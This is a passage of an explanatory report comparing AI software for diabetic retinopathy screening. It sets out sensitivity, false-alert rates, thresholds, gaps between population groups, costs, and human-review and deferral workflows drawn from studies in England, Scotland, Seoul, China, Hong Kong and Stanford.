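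For every 100,000 visits, MONA would send 22,800 sets to graders and EyeArt 48,500. EyeArt would find about 1,700 more people with referable disease, or one for about every 15 extra readings. Moving from EyeArt to NEC would add another 25,000 readings and find about 60 more people, or one for roughly every 400 extra readings. EyeCheckup sent graders more work than EyeArt and found less disease, so on these results there is no reason to prefer it to EyeArt, however workload is weighed against missed disease.

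England's quality standard for human graders requires a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease. Only Remidio met both requirements at its main threshold. The specificity requirement is meant to prevent needless hospital referrals, so it matters less for AI used as a filter. On sensitivity alone, MONA and Retmarker fell just short and the other six passed.

Most of the missed disease was mild retinopathy with maculopathy (R1M1), which made up about three-quarters of the referable cases. Sensitivity for R1M1 ranged from 79.5% to 98.3% across systems, but every system had a sensitivity of at least 96.7% for pre-proliferative disease (R2) and at least 95.8% for proliferative disease (R3). On the same visits, primary graders marked 95.4% of R2 and 95.8% of R3 cases as referable, though they noted at least some retinopathy in 99.4% and 98.4%, respectively.

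Rudnicka and colleagues also examined 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good eyesight, and checked what happened to those the software had cleared. Depending on the system, 5 to 24 of the cleared patients needed urgent referral to hospital for retinopathy, and another 6 to 56 needed a less urgent referral. Most of the rest went to a local clinic for more photographs within six months. By this measure, even the least sensitive systems rarely missed people who needed to see a specialist quickly.

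A programme can also find more disease without changing the threshold by sending graders the images of everyone whose eyesight is 6/12 or worse. This partly makes up for the fact that the software cannot apply the eyesight rule for maculopathy. Sending these extra images raised MONA's sensitivity from 84.2% to 88.1%, but it also raised the share of visits sent to graders from 22.8% to 35.1%. EyeArt's sensitivity rose by only half a percentage point, while the share of visits sent to graders rose by about 5 points.

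### What a second threshold changed

Six of the eight systems had another approved threshold, intended for more severe disease. *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025) also reports results at these thresholds, which show the effect of changing the threshold without changing the software.

| System and threshold | Sensitivity for referable disease | False alerts among people without referable disease | Sensitivity for R2 | Sensitivity for R3 |
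|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt, main | 98.2% | 39.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| EyeArt, second | 95.1% | 24.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| NEC, main | 98.7% | 69.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| NEC, second | 94.8% | 44.7% | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| EyeCheckup, main | 95.8% | 60.1% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| EyeCheckup, second | 23.9% | 8.2% | 48.5% | 64.8% |

Across the study, EyeArt's main threshold produced about 26,600 more false alerts than its second threshold and found about 760 more cases, or one additional case for every 35 additional false alerts. About 710 of those cases were R1M1 and about 60 were R2 or R3. A programme that mainly wants to find R2 and R3 might prefer the second threshold, which would send graders about 35% of visits instead of 48.5%. A programme that wants to find maculopathy early has more reason to keep the main threshold.

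EyeCheckup's second threshold would be dangerous in a filter, because it clears about half of R2 cases and a third of R3 cases. Its low false positive rate would look attractive to anyone who did not also check its sensitivity for severe disease.

Changing the threshold cannot make up for weaker software. At sensitivities of about 95% to 96%, EyeArt raised false alerts for 24% of people without referable disease, NEC for 45% and EyeCheckup for 60%.

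### Differences between groups of people

The same threshold can produce very different false alert rates in different groups. These are the rates for four of the systems among people without referable disease.

| System | White | Black | South Asian | Aged 30–44 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 25.4% | 66.4% |
| EyeArt | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% | 32.4% | 56.2% |
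| MONA | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Retmarker | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% | 17.3% | 40.4% |

Among ethnic groups, DRISTi raised more false alerts for White people, while EyeArt raised more for Black people. Age may explain part of DRISTi's gap, since White patients were older on average. Age can't explain EyeArt's gap, because Black patients were about three years younger than White patients and EyeArt flagged older people more often. A programme therefore cannot use one product's results to predict how another will perform in its population.

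Differences by sex and by neighbourhood deprivation were generally smaller. DRISTi had the widest deprivation gap, with 40.5% in the most deprived areas and 51.6% in the least deprived.

Within a system, sensitivity for R2 and R3 typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, though by up to 7 between age groups. The gaps were larger for R1M1. MONA detected 86.6% of R1M1 in people under 30 and 71.8% in those aged 75 or over.

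Older people were more likely to have a false alert and also more likely to have their disease missed. An age-specific threshold could reduce one problem only by making the other worse. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is cataracts and small pupils, which spoil photographs. Human graders also missed more disease in older people. Retaking poor photographs may therefore help more than changing the threshold.

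A programme can use these figures to adjust its workload estimate for the age of its population. Among 1,000 people without referable disease, EyeArt would raise about 330 false alerts if they were all aged 45 to 59, and about 560 if they were all 75 or over. A service for an older population would have too few graders if it planned using the average rate.

### Images that nobody can grade

The worked example assumed that every image was good enough to grade. In London, graders finally classed 5,622 visits, or 2.8%, as ungradable. The share was 0.7% among people under 45 and 6.8% among those aged 75 or over. If 300 people with ungradable images were added to the 10,000 in the example, and the software sent all of them to graders, the number of image sets to review would rise from 2,750 to 3,050. Those 300 people would then also need a slit-lamp examination.

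Software may also reject images that a person could grade. If it rejects a share u of all sets, regardless of disease, graders receive:

N × [u + (1 − u) × share flagged among the rest]

At the 8% to 39% rejection rates in the Thai clinics, rejected images would make up a large part of the workload. A 20% rejection rate would raise the number of image sets for human review in the example from 2,750 to 4,200, before the audit. A manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity figures may exclude rejected images, so a programme should also ask for the rejection rate.

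The opposite mistake, clearing images that are too poor to judge, saves work but is less safe. According to Rudnicka and colleagues, EyeArt flagged 95.9% of the visits that graders classed as ungradable, while MONA flagged 36.2% and cleared the other 3,600 or so. Some of those patients may have had healthy eyes, but if MONA had been used as a filter, they would all have missed the slit-lamp examination that the current rules require.

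### False positives that are really disease

All these figures use the final human grade as the correct answer, so some of the graders' mistakes count as false positives or misses by the AI.

*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2024) estimates how often this happens. The study used 736,083 photographs of 237,824 people from Lifeline Express, a national screening programme in China. Graders with English NHS certificates had already read the photographs. The researchers compared these grades with an AI system's results, counting only R2 and R3 as referable. They asked two ophthalmologists to grade random samples of the cases where the two disagreed, without seeing the original grade or the AI result. A senior ophthalmologist settled any differences between the ophthalmologists.

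Of 2,710 images that had counted as AI false positives, 140 (5.2%) did show referable disease. Laser scars were the most common sign that the original graders had missed. Of 880 images that had counted as AI misses, 560 (63.6%) did not show referable disease. The graders had often mistaken severe short-sightedness or marks on the image for retinopathy, and some of the retinas looked normal.

When the researchers applied these error rates to the whole collection, the AI's estimated sensitivity per image rose from 79.6% to 92.1%, while its estimated specificity rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%. About 1.2% of the human grades were wrong, but because referable disease was rare, those errors changed the sensitivity estimate considerably.

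Most false positives were therefore real errors by the AI, so a programme cannot blame a high false alert rate on its graders. But the 5% that were real disease still matter when many people are screened. Counting people instead of images, the study's error rates imply that the AI correctly flagged about 1,700 people whom graders had wrongly cleared. If 5.2% of the 1,800 false alerts in the worked example were also real disease, that would be about 94 people. A grader who overruled the AI in those cases would send home people whose disease needed attention.

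The study probably overstates the AI's accuracy. The ophthalmologists reviewed only images on which the AI and the graders had disagreed, so the correction could only improve the AI's score. Disease that both had missed was still counted as a correct all-clear. A fairer check would also sample images on which the AI and the graders agreed.

The London figures may contain similar errors, because only one person read most of the normal images. Rudnicka and colleagues cite earlier research in which graders missed 11% of background retinopathy and 2% to 4% of referable disease.

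### Testing the threshold locally

Lower prevalence reduces the share of flags that are correct, and a programme can calculate the new share from the formulas. A different camera, worse photographs or an older population can change sensitivity and specificity, and no formula predicts by how much. Doshi and Shah chose their threshold on one part of a public image collection and tested it on another part, but they warn that it may not suit other cameras or populations.

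In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, an earlier version of the system had a specificity of 98.5% in its developers' tests, which means false alerts on 1.5% of images without referable disease. In China's national programme, the false-alert rate was 8.4%, and correcting the human grades reduced it only to 7.9%. A programme that had planned its staffing from the developers' figure would have had about five times as many false alerts as it expected.

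A programme can test software before launch by running it on all the images from a recent period, including poor-quality ones, and comparing the results with the final grades. If the supplier provides the underlying scores, the programme can count flags and misses at several thresholds from a single run. It should choose the threshold on some of the images and check it on the rest, because a threshold tested on the same images used to choose it will appear to perform better than it does. It should count flags and misses separately for each grade and age group, and have someone re-grade a sample without seeing the earlier answers.

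A fairly small test is enough to estimate workload. With 1,000 people without referable disease and a false alert rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Estimating sensitivity takes a larger test because fewer people have referable disease. Estimating a sensitivity of 95% to within 3 points takes about 200 people with referable disease, which means screening 2,000 people at 10% prevalence or 10,000 at 2%.

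Missed severe disease is even harder to measure locally. About 1% of the London visits had a final grade of R3, so a local test of 2,000 people would include only about 20 such cases, too few to tell whether the software misses 1% or 10% of them. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that they would need about 200,000 visits to compare sensitivity for R3 precisely between ethnic groups. A single programme can measure its own false alerts and ungradable images, but to estimate how often the software misses R3, it will have to rely on large studies of the same software at the same threshold.

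## Having people check only the images the AI flags

With an AI filter, graders can overrule the AI's false positives, but they never see most of the disease it misses, as in the worked example. If they judge each image as they would without the AI, the filter cannot raise the pathway's sensitivity, because it only removes images from their review.

A filter could help graders find more disease than they would alone only if it changed how they read, for instance by giving them more time for each image or making them look harder at flagged ones. Studies of filters are therefore mainly useful for measuring how much disease graders miss because of the filter, relative to how much reading it saves them.

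### A simulated filter in Seoul

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, using 6,904 photographs of 2,593 patients at Seoul National University Hospital. Three retina specialists each read every photograph without seeing the AI's results. The researchers then simulated a filter by changing the specialists' answers to "no disease" for every photograph the AI had cleared and keeping their answers for those it had flagged.

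The researchers scored each specialist against the answer the other two agreed on, and left out the 1.2% to 2.3% of photographs on which those two disagreed. Their definition of diabetic retinopathy was close to that of referable disease: moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina).

| Specialist | Photographs still read | Sensitivity without filter | Sensitivity with filter | Specificity without filter | Specificity with filter |
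|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.3% | 95.6% | 92.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Second | 7.3% | 92.9% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Third | 8.0% | 86.5% | 83.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Average | | 91.7% | 88.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The filter cut reading by about 92% and lowered sensitivity by 3.3 percentage points. Judging from the percentages, all three specialists agreed on 417 photographs with disease, and the AI did not flag 15 of these. The same 15 photographs account for the whole loss in every row, so the three similar falls are a single finding.

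In return, the filter prevented about 21 false positives each for the first and third specialists, and none for the second, who had not made any. Specificity could barely rise because these specialists rarely called a healthy eye diseased. The first specialist made this mistake more often with age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people, so the gain there was larger, with specificity rising from 92.0% to 96.1%.

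The researchers had set the AI's threshold on other images, aiming for 99% sensitivity, but it caught only 96.4% of the 417 photographs. They also tried a stricter setting that aimed for 99.5%, which cut the loss of sensitivity from about 3 points to about 1 but raised the share of photographs for specialists to read from 7–8% to 8–9%. On a rough calculation, specialists would read about 70 more photographs to recover ten of the 15 it had missed, which most programmes would probably accept.

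A screening programme should expect its graders to read more than 8% of images. The researchers removed ungradable photographs, which a real filter would send to people. They also left out photographs on which specialists disagreed, many of which are probably hard for the AI too. For macular degeneration, where disagreement was most common, the AI flagged 19.6% of the full collection but only 13.5% to 16.8% of the photographs kept for the analysis.

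The simulation could not show how specialists behave when they know the AI has flagged an image. Two of the four researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes the software. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as the first of two readers on what appears to be the same collection, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

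### Scotland's programme and similar filters in England

Screeners in Scotland take one photograph of each eye and use drops only if a small pupil makes the image unclear. Image sets that the national software, iGradingM, does not clear go to a level 1 grader. If that grader finds retinopathy or cannot grade the images, a level 2 grader reviews them and sends anything worse than mild retinopathy to level 3. Up to three people can therefore overrule a flag, but the software's decision to clear images is normally final.

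Before the programme adopted automated grading, its managers asked for an audit of whether the software would be safe, robust and effective. In *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues describe software that checks image quality and then looks for microaneurysms and dot haemorrhages, which are among the earliest signs of retinopathy. Eyes with severe disease usually have these small lesions too, so the software can flag those eyes without recognising the severe disease itself.

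*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman, Charnley and colleagues, 2011) compares the results of three Scottish studies that tested the software before national use. The software detected 95.0% to 98.1% of people with referable disease and would have removed 38% to 46% of the image sets from the graders' queue. In the largest study, it missed 31 of 1,634 people with referable disease but none of the 504 with pre-proliferative or proliferative retinopathy.

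Goatman and colleagues then ran the software on 8,267 visits to a South London service, which took two photographs of each eye and used drops for everyone. The software again flagged all 192 cases of pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. But it also flagged 43% to 60% of people with no retinopathy, depending on which lesions it was set to detect and whether it analysed both photographs or only the macula-centred one.

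Using both photographs added work for little benefit. When the software looked only for microaneurysms, adding the second photograph meant that graders read another 688 image sets and found five more people with referable maculopathy, or about one for every 138 extra sets.

The researchers also followed up the maculopathy that the software had missed and found records for 11 of the 14 cases. Eight of those patients later had a detailed retinal scan, and one had laser treatment ten months after screening. Most of the misses were borderline. Expert graders from other English programmes agreed unanimously on only six of 16 missed eyes, which included two with ungradable images.

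A newer system, EyeArt 2.1, would have left graders with less to read. Heydon, Egan and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, ran it on images from 30,405 visits to three English programmes, alongside normal grading. Graders would still have had to read about half of the image sets. The software cleared none of the 462 people with R2 or R3, but it cleared 17 of the 1,001 with milder retinopathy and maculopathy.

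Poor images were a bigger problem than missed maculopathy. EyeArt cleared 78 of the 739 people whose photographs graders had found ungradable, more than four times the number of maculopathy cases it missed. If the programmes had relied on the filter, those 78 people would have missed their slit-lamp examination.

Scotland may be able to improve its filter. In 2024, Fleming, Mellor and colleagues compared iGradingM with a deep learning system they had trained on the programme's images. On images from a quality-assurance exercise, the newer system raised fewer false alerts at the same sensitivity. When they ran it on about 950,000 past visits, it flagged 44% and detected 98.5% of referable disease.

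The second result may be somewhat too favourable, because the researchers treated the programme's final grades as correct, and most of the all-clear grades since 2011 have come from iGradingM itself.

The UK National Screening Committee review judged iGradingM unfavourably, using the same study. Human graders detected 95.8% of the images with any retinopathy in the quality-assurance exercise. Both iGradingM alone and the full Scottish pathway, which includes human graders, detected significantly fewer.

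The finding does not mean that Scotland misses a lot of referable disease, because the target was any retinopathy, including background changes that would not lead to referral. The organisers chose the exercise's 744 images to include many difficult cases, and about 91% showed retinopathy. Graders also took the test outside their normal work, when they may have been more careful than usual. The reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias because of how it selected both images and graders' readings.

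The table puts these results beside those from Seoul.

| Software and setting | Share that people would still read | Referable disease the software cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish software, largest Scottish study | 62% | 31 of 1,634 (1.9%) |
| Scottish software, South London, microaneurysms on macular photographs only | 62% | 9 of 587 (1.5%) |
| EyeArt 2.1, three English programmes | 50% | 17 of 1,463 (1.2%) |
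| Deep learning system, Scotland | 44% | 348 of 22,948 (1.5%) |
| VUNO software, Seoul | 7–8% | 15 of 417 (3.6%) |

The first four filters flag any retinopathy, whereas the Seoul filter flags only moderate or worse disease. Graders using one of the first four read many images of mild retinopathy, but the software clears someone with referable disease only if it misses even the small lesions. The studies counted disease differently, so readers cannot use the table to rank the products. It does suggest that a filter that flags any retinopathy would remove roughly half of a programme's first readings.

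Grading time will probably fall by less than the number of images, because the filter removes normal retinas, which a grader can often clear quickly. A higher proportion of the remaining images show lesions, are of poor quality or are borderline.

### How many false alerts a human check removes

Human review of flagged images is most valuable when the software raises many false alerts. In a Stanford study that the UK National Screening Committee reviewed, Dow and colleagues used LumineticsCore at seven primary care sites in the San Francisco Bay Area and compared its results with in-person examinations. The AI detected 95.5% of people with more than mild retinopathy (sensitivity) but cleared only 60.3% of those without it (specificity). When retina specialists also read the images that the AI had flagged, specificity rose to 98.2% and sensitivity stayed the same.

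The comparison covered only 80 patients, 22 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. The percentages therefore correspond to about 23 false alerts, and the specialists cancelled all but one of them.

Specialists who read photographs without the AI detected the disease in only 69.5% of the people who had it. Readers who normally miss three cases in ten would be expected to cancel some of the AI's correct flags, yet in the combined result they seem to have cancelled none. They may have looked harder because they knew the AI had flagged the image, but chance is also a plausible explanation. The figure for specialists alone came from a different set of 122 patients and has an uncertainty range of 51% to 88%.

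Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee rated the study at high risk of bias in every area they assessed, and noted that one author held stock in an AI company. The study is reasonable evidence that specialists can dismiss most false alerts, but weak evidence that they can do so without missing any disease.

The Stanford study also shows that an AI filter saves less work when the photographs are poor. The clinics did not use drops to widen patients' pupils, and the AI could grade only 62.5% of visits, compared with 93.1% for the specialists. When specialists read the images that the AI had rejected, about 96% of visits produced a usable result. But they had to read more than a third of the image sets in addition to the ones the AI flagged.

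Human checking also removed false positives on a larger scale in the Lingtou Eye Cohort Study, which follows government employees in Guangzhou, China. Only 12% had diabetes when they joined. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach*, ran their own AI on 33,115 photographs from the first round. It flagged 480. Graders confirmed pre-proliferative or proliferative retinopathy in 191 of these and rejected the other 289. Without this check, six in ten flags would have led to a mistaken referral.

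The study's reported sensitivity of 97.0% covers only the photographs that people read again: the flagged ones, 624 others from the same patients, and a random 1,500 of the nearly 32,000 that the AI had cleared. Graders found seven cases that the AI had missed. If all seven were in the random sample, there were probably about 150 misses in the full collection, and the true sensitivity was below 60%. The published figure may be about right if all seven were instead among the flagged patients' other photographs.

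The published specificity of 87.9%, by contrast, is too low. The AI raised 289 false alerts among roughly 32,000 gradable photographs without referable disease, which is less than 1%. The published figure is lower because people re-read every false alert but only a small share of the photographs the AI correctly cleared.

### What a filter costs

Wang and colleagues also estimated how much the filter saved on 88,363 photographs that the cohort study collected between 2011 and 2017. People read 8,975 of them, which took 55 hours and cost $1,544. Reading all 88,363 would have taken an estimated 543 hours and cost $15,202, so the filter cut the cost of grading by 90%.

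That estimate favours the filter because it leaves out the price of the software and assumes that a normal photograph takes as long to read as a flagged one. The AI also failed to grade 4,121 photographs, and the researchers did not send all of these to graders. A screening programme would have to send them all, which could increase the reading by almost half.

Using AI as a filter can cost less than either human grading or full automation, because reading an image is much cheaper than a needless hospital visit. The earlier example of 10,000 people assigns a cost of one unit to each reading and 20 to each false referral. Graders alone would cost 19,000 units, and autonomous AI would cost 36,000 because nobody would stop its 1,800 false referrals. A filter would cost about 5,300, or 10,700 if the grader cleared only 80% of the false alerts. These totals leave out the cost of the software and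 the harm from missed disease.

The estimate that Singapore could save 20% comes from a 2020 model by Xie and colleagues that compared human, semi-automated and fully automated screening. The estimate is now dated because software, wages and referral costs have changed since then. These also differ between countries.

In England, it may be better to replace the first human grader with the software than to have the software filter images for that grader. Heydon and colleagues report that their group's earlier analysis found replacement more cost-effective. That analysis dates from 2016–17, and the UK National Screening Committee review found no recent UK study to compare with it.

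### A second test instead of a second reader

A second reader looks at the same photograph as the first, so neither can see what it doesn't show. A flat photograph does not measure retinal thickness, for example, so graders have to rely on indirect signs of macular oedema. Retina Today notes that photograph-based programmes therefore refer many people to specialists for suspected oedema that they do not have. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans the retina in three dimensions and shows the swelling itself.

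*An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang, Ran, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Hong Kong that used AI to read OCT scans as a second test. The trial enrolled 276 people whom the territory's screening programme suspected of having macular oedema. The control group went straight to a specialist, as usual. The other group had an OCT scan, which the AI classified as oedema, no oedema or uncertain, and ophthalmologists judged the uncertain cases.

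For ethical reasons, everyone saw a specialist, including people whom the new pathway would have sent home. This let the researchers check whether the pathway had missed anyone. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where the team developed the system, published the counts behind the results.

| Result | Photographs only | Photographs, then AI-read OCT |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 139 | 137 |
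| Referred under the pathway's rules | 139 | 54 |
| Referred and had macular oedema | 43 | 41 |
| Referred without macular oedema | 96 | 13 |
| Share of referrals that were false | 69.1% | 24.1% |
| Share of people without oedema who were referred | 100% | 13.5% |

The trial's "false-positive referral rates" of 69.1% and 24.1% are the percentages of referrals that were false positives. The usual false positive rate, which is the percentage of people not needing referral who were referred anyway, fell from 100% to 13.5%. It was 100% in the control pathway because that pathway referred everyone in the trial.

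The second test missed none of the 41 people with macular oedema, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 9%. The option to answer "uncertain" probably helped. The AI classified only 39 people as having oedema, so at least two of the 41 were among the 17 uncertain cases. A system that had to answer yes or no might have missed them.

In an earlier phase with 603 patients, the AI detected 98.8% of scans with oedema and cleared 90.7% of those without it. It could not grade 7% of the scans and was uncertain about another 4%, so a clinic would need someone to deal with about one scan in nine. HealthDay (2026) reports that several of the researchers have ties to industry and two hold related patents, which is a good reason for an independent trial.

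The trial is strong evidence for adding an OCT scan before referral, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the AI, because nobody in the control group had a scan before referral. If a trained person had read the same scans, false referrals might have fallen just as much. A trial that gave everyone a scan and compared AI with human readers would separate the two effects.

A programme should choose between a second reader and a second test based on what causes its false referrals. If the AI mistakes dust or reflections for disease, a person can correct the error from the same photograph at little cost. If graders refer people because photographs cannot show whether the macula is swollen, a scan is more likely to help than another reader, who would face the same uncertainty.

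An OCT scan needs a machine and an operator, but only people with suspected maculopathy would be scanned. In the London comparison, about three-quarters of referable cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy, so this second test could affect a large share of a programme's referrals. The benefit would be smaller in places that already scan these patients in a surveillance clinic before they see a specialist. The scan also would not help people the AI has already cleared.

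### Eye diseases the AI was not built to find

A filter can also leave signs of other eye diseases unread. About 310 of the Seoul photographs showed retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein that can damage sight, and at least 560 showed age-related macular degeneration. If the AI had checked only for diabetic retinopathy, it would have sent about 500 photographs to a specialist, at least 400 of which showed that disease. So most of the photographs with the other two diseases would have gone unread, unless the diseases often occurred in the same eye. The photographs came from hospital patients, so other diseases would be less common in a screening programme, but a programme also screens far more people.

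Software that looks for more diseases closes part of this gap, but it gives specialists more photographs to read. When Park and colleagues sent specialists every photograph that the AI flagged for any of three diseases, the share to read rose from 7–8% to 28–30%. With this combined filter, average sensitivity for having at least one of the diseases fell only slightly, from 91.2% to 90.4%. The combined filter may also have caught some diabetic retinopathy that a filter for that disease alone missed. The single-disease filter missed 15 photographs that all three specialists had labelled as diabetic retinopathy. The combined filter missed 12 that all three had called diseased, but only five of those were labelled as diabetic retinopathy. The AI had probably flagged most of the other diabetic retinopathy photographs for a different disease.

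How well a filter works depends on the disease. The filter missed no cases of vein occlusion that specialists would have found. For macular degeneration, average sensitivity fell from 85.7% to 84.5%, and the stricter threshold barely helped, although it raised the share of photographs to read from 14–17% to 18–22%. Early macular degeneration can look like normal ageing, and the specialists often disagreed about it. A programme that adds diseases to its filter therefore needs a separate threshold and safety check for each one.

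Even the combined filter missed damage outside its three categories. Seven of the 12 missed photographs were labelled as macular degeneration, but three of these showed patches of wasted retina caused by severe short-sightedness. The specialists had no box for "other abnormality", so they may have chosen the nearest label. The AI was arguably right that these eyes did not have macular degeneration, but its all-clear would have meant that nobody checked the damaged retinas. The five missed photographs with diabetic retinopathy included one with advanced disease and scar-like tissue, and one with old laser scars, so the software can miss even severe disease when the retina looks unusual.

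The AI also flags some eyes with other diseases that look like diabetic damage. In the Lingtou study, about half of the 289 false alerts came from eyes with another problem: 102 from damage due to short-sightedness, 28 from macular degeneration, nine from wasting of the retina and eight from blocked vessels. A grader whose only task is to confirm or reject diabetic retinopathy would cancel all of these alerts, so programmes that use a filter should give graders a way to record and refer other problems they see.

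These accidental finds cannot replace a deliberate search for other eye diseases. Wang and colleagues did not count how many eyes with the same problems the AI had cleared, and a disease that does not resemble diabetic damage may rarely trigger a flag. For example, the Seoul software does not check for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Patients may reasonably assume that someone has checked their photographs for anything wrong, so a letter based on the AI's all-clear should include a list of the diseases covered and a reminder that they still need ordinary eye tests.

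## Sending clinicians the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI

An AI filter sends graders every image the AI flags and almost none of those it clears. Deferral instead sends clinicians the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI, whether or not the AI flags them. For example, a clinician can receive an image the AI would clear if the AI tends to miss disease in similar images, and a flagged image can lead straight to referral if a clinician is unlikely to improve the decision.

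Deferral could therefore catch some of the disease that a filter misses. But it needs more information, because the programme has to estimate both the AI's and the clinician's error rates on each kind of case.

### When a reading is worth its cost

Suppose the AI is wrong on 6% of cases of a certain kind and a clinician on 4%, and each error costs 100 units. Leaving such a case to the AI costs 6 units on average. Sending it to the clinician costs an average of 4 units plus the cost of the reading, so it is worthwhile if the reading costs less than 2 units. If the reading costs 3 units, the programme should leave the case to the AI, even though the clinician is more accurate.

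The general rule is to defer when:

clinician's expected error cost + cost of the reading < AI's expected error cost

Misses and false positives are rarely equally harmful. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026), a routing system for glaucoma, gives missed disease the higher cost, which can change which cases are worth deferring. Take the earlier invented costs of 1 unit for a reading and 20 for a needless hospital visit, and add a cost of 100 for a missed case. If the AI clears an image and has a 6% chance of being wrong, the expected cost of missed disease is 6 units. A clinician with a 4% chance of missing disease would reduce that by 2 units, which is more than the reading costs, so the programme should defer. If the AI flags an image with the same chance of error, the expected cost of a needless visit is only 1.2 units. A clinician with a 4% chance of error would save at most 0.4 units, which is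 less than the reading costs.

The hard part is estimating the two error rates for a case that nobody has read yet.

### A band of scores around the threshold

The simplest method treats scores near the threshold as uncertain. The programme replaces the single threshold with two. The AI clears cases that score below the lower one and refers those above the upper one, and a clinician reads everything in between.

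In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated this with mammograms from the German screening programme. They chose the thresholds on one set of exams and tested them on others, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that had supplied no training data. The table shows the results at those two sites.

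| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Band from 95% sensitivity to 99% specificity | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Band from 97% sensitivity to 98% specificity | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Band from 99% sensitivity to 95% specificity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

When exams with middling AI scores went to the radiologist, the AI correctly cleared 63% of exams. Together, they found more cancer than the radiologist alone and had about one-seventh fewer false positives. The AI was less accurate than the radiologist overall, but many of its mistakes were on the exams with middling scores. On exams with very high or very low scores, it was more accurate than the radiologist.

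The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every decision the AI made outside the band. It also counted only cancers that screening had found, so it could not show how often the AI cleared a cancer that both original readers had missed. The company Vara funded the study and employed its first author.

A retinal programme that already uses a filter would probably gain less from a band. If graders already read every flagged image, extending the band to include some cleared images is the same as lowering the filter's threshold. The band adds something new only above its upper threshold, where the AI refers people without a grader reading their images. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, an upper threshold with 98% specificity would cause 180 unread false referrals among the 9,000 people without referable disease. The filter left 90 to 360 false referrals, depending on how many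 false alerts the graders cleared. The German band reduced false positives compared with radiologists who read every exam, which is easier than reducing them compared with a filter.

Any deferral method should therefore do better than a lower threshold that gives clinicians the same amount of reading. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) makes this comparison on a public collection of retinal photographs. A threshold low enough to catch every case caused many false positives, whereas deferring uncertain images kept specificity much higher among the images the AI decided. That specificity excludes the deferred images, which are often the hardest, so a programme would also need to count clinicians' false positives on those images.

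Routing can catch more unsafe decisions if it uses information besides the AI's score. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for several retinal diseases that also considers whether a verifier disagrees with the main model. With the weaker of the models tested, and with clinicians able to review 20% of cases, the system caught 119 of 280 unsafe decisions and left 161 unreviewed. Reviewing the lowest-confidence cases instead caught 88, and reviewing a random 20% would have caught about 56.

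### A rule learned from past readings

An AI's uncertainty about an image does not show whether a clinician would read it better. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 benchmark of uncertainty methods for retinal photographs, describes selective prediction, in which a model refers the cases it is unsure about to an ophthalmologist. If those images are just as hard for the ophthalmologist, the referral takes up the ophthalmologist's time without improving the decision.

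*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that learns which cases to send to clinicians. It learns this from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome for each past case. Because CoDoC is trained after the diagnostic AI is finished, it also works with commercial software that a programme cannot modify.

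Suppose 100 past cases scored just below the AI's threshold, and six of those people had the disease. The AI cleared everyone, so it made six errors. Clinicians missed two of the six and wrongly flagged two of the other 94, so they made four. These are the 6% and 4% error rates in the earlier example. Deferring all 100 cases to clinicians would find four more people with the disease and add two false positives.

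CoDoC makes this comparison at every score and defers wherever the clinician has the advantage. The programme chooses a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, and the rule maximises:

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

A higher λ favours finding disease over avoiding false positives. The programme can also add a penalty for each deferral to limit the workload. Because few past cases share the same score, CoDoC smooths the error rates across neighbouring scores. This smoothing mattered when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases to learn from. With large collections, searching directly for the best two thresholds worked almost as well.

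Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists read each exam and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC either accepted the AI's decision or sent the exam through that process. It found about as many cancers as the radiologists' process alone and cut radiologist readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam. The main result is a 25% reduction in false positives, but the reported rise in specificity, from 96.1% to 96.9%, implies a reduction of about 20%.

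English retinal screening has less reading to save, since the current pathway needed only about 1.4 readings per person in the invented screening round.

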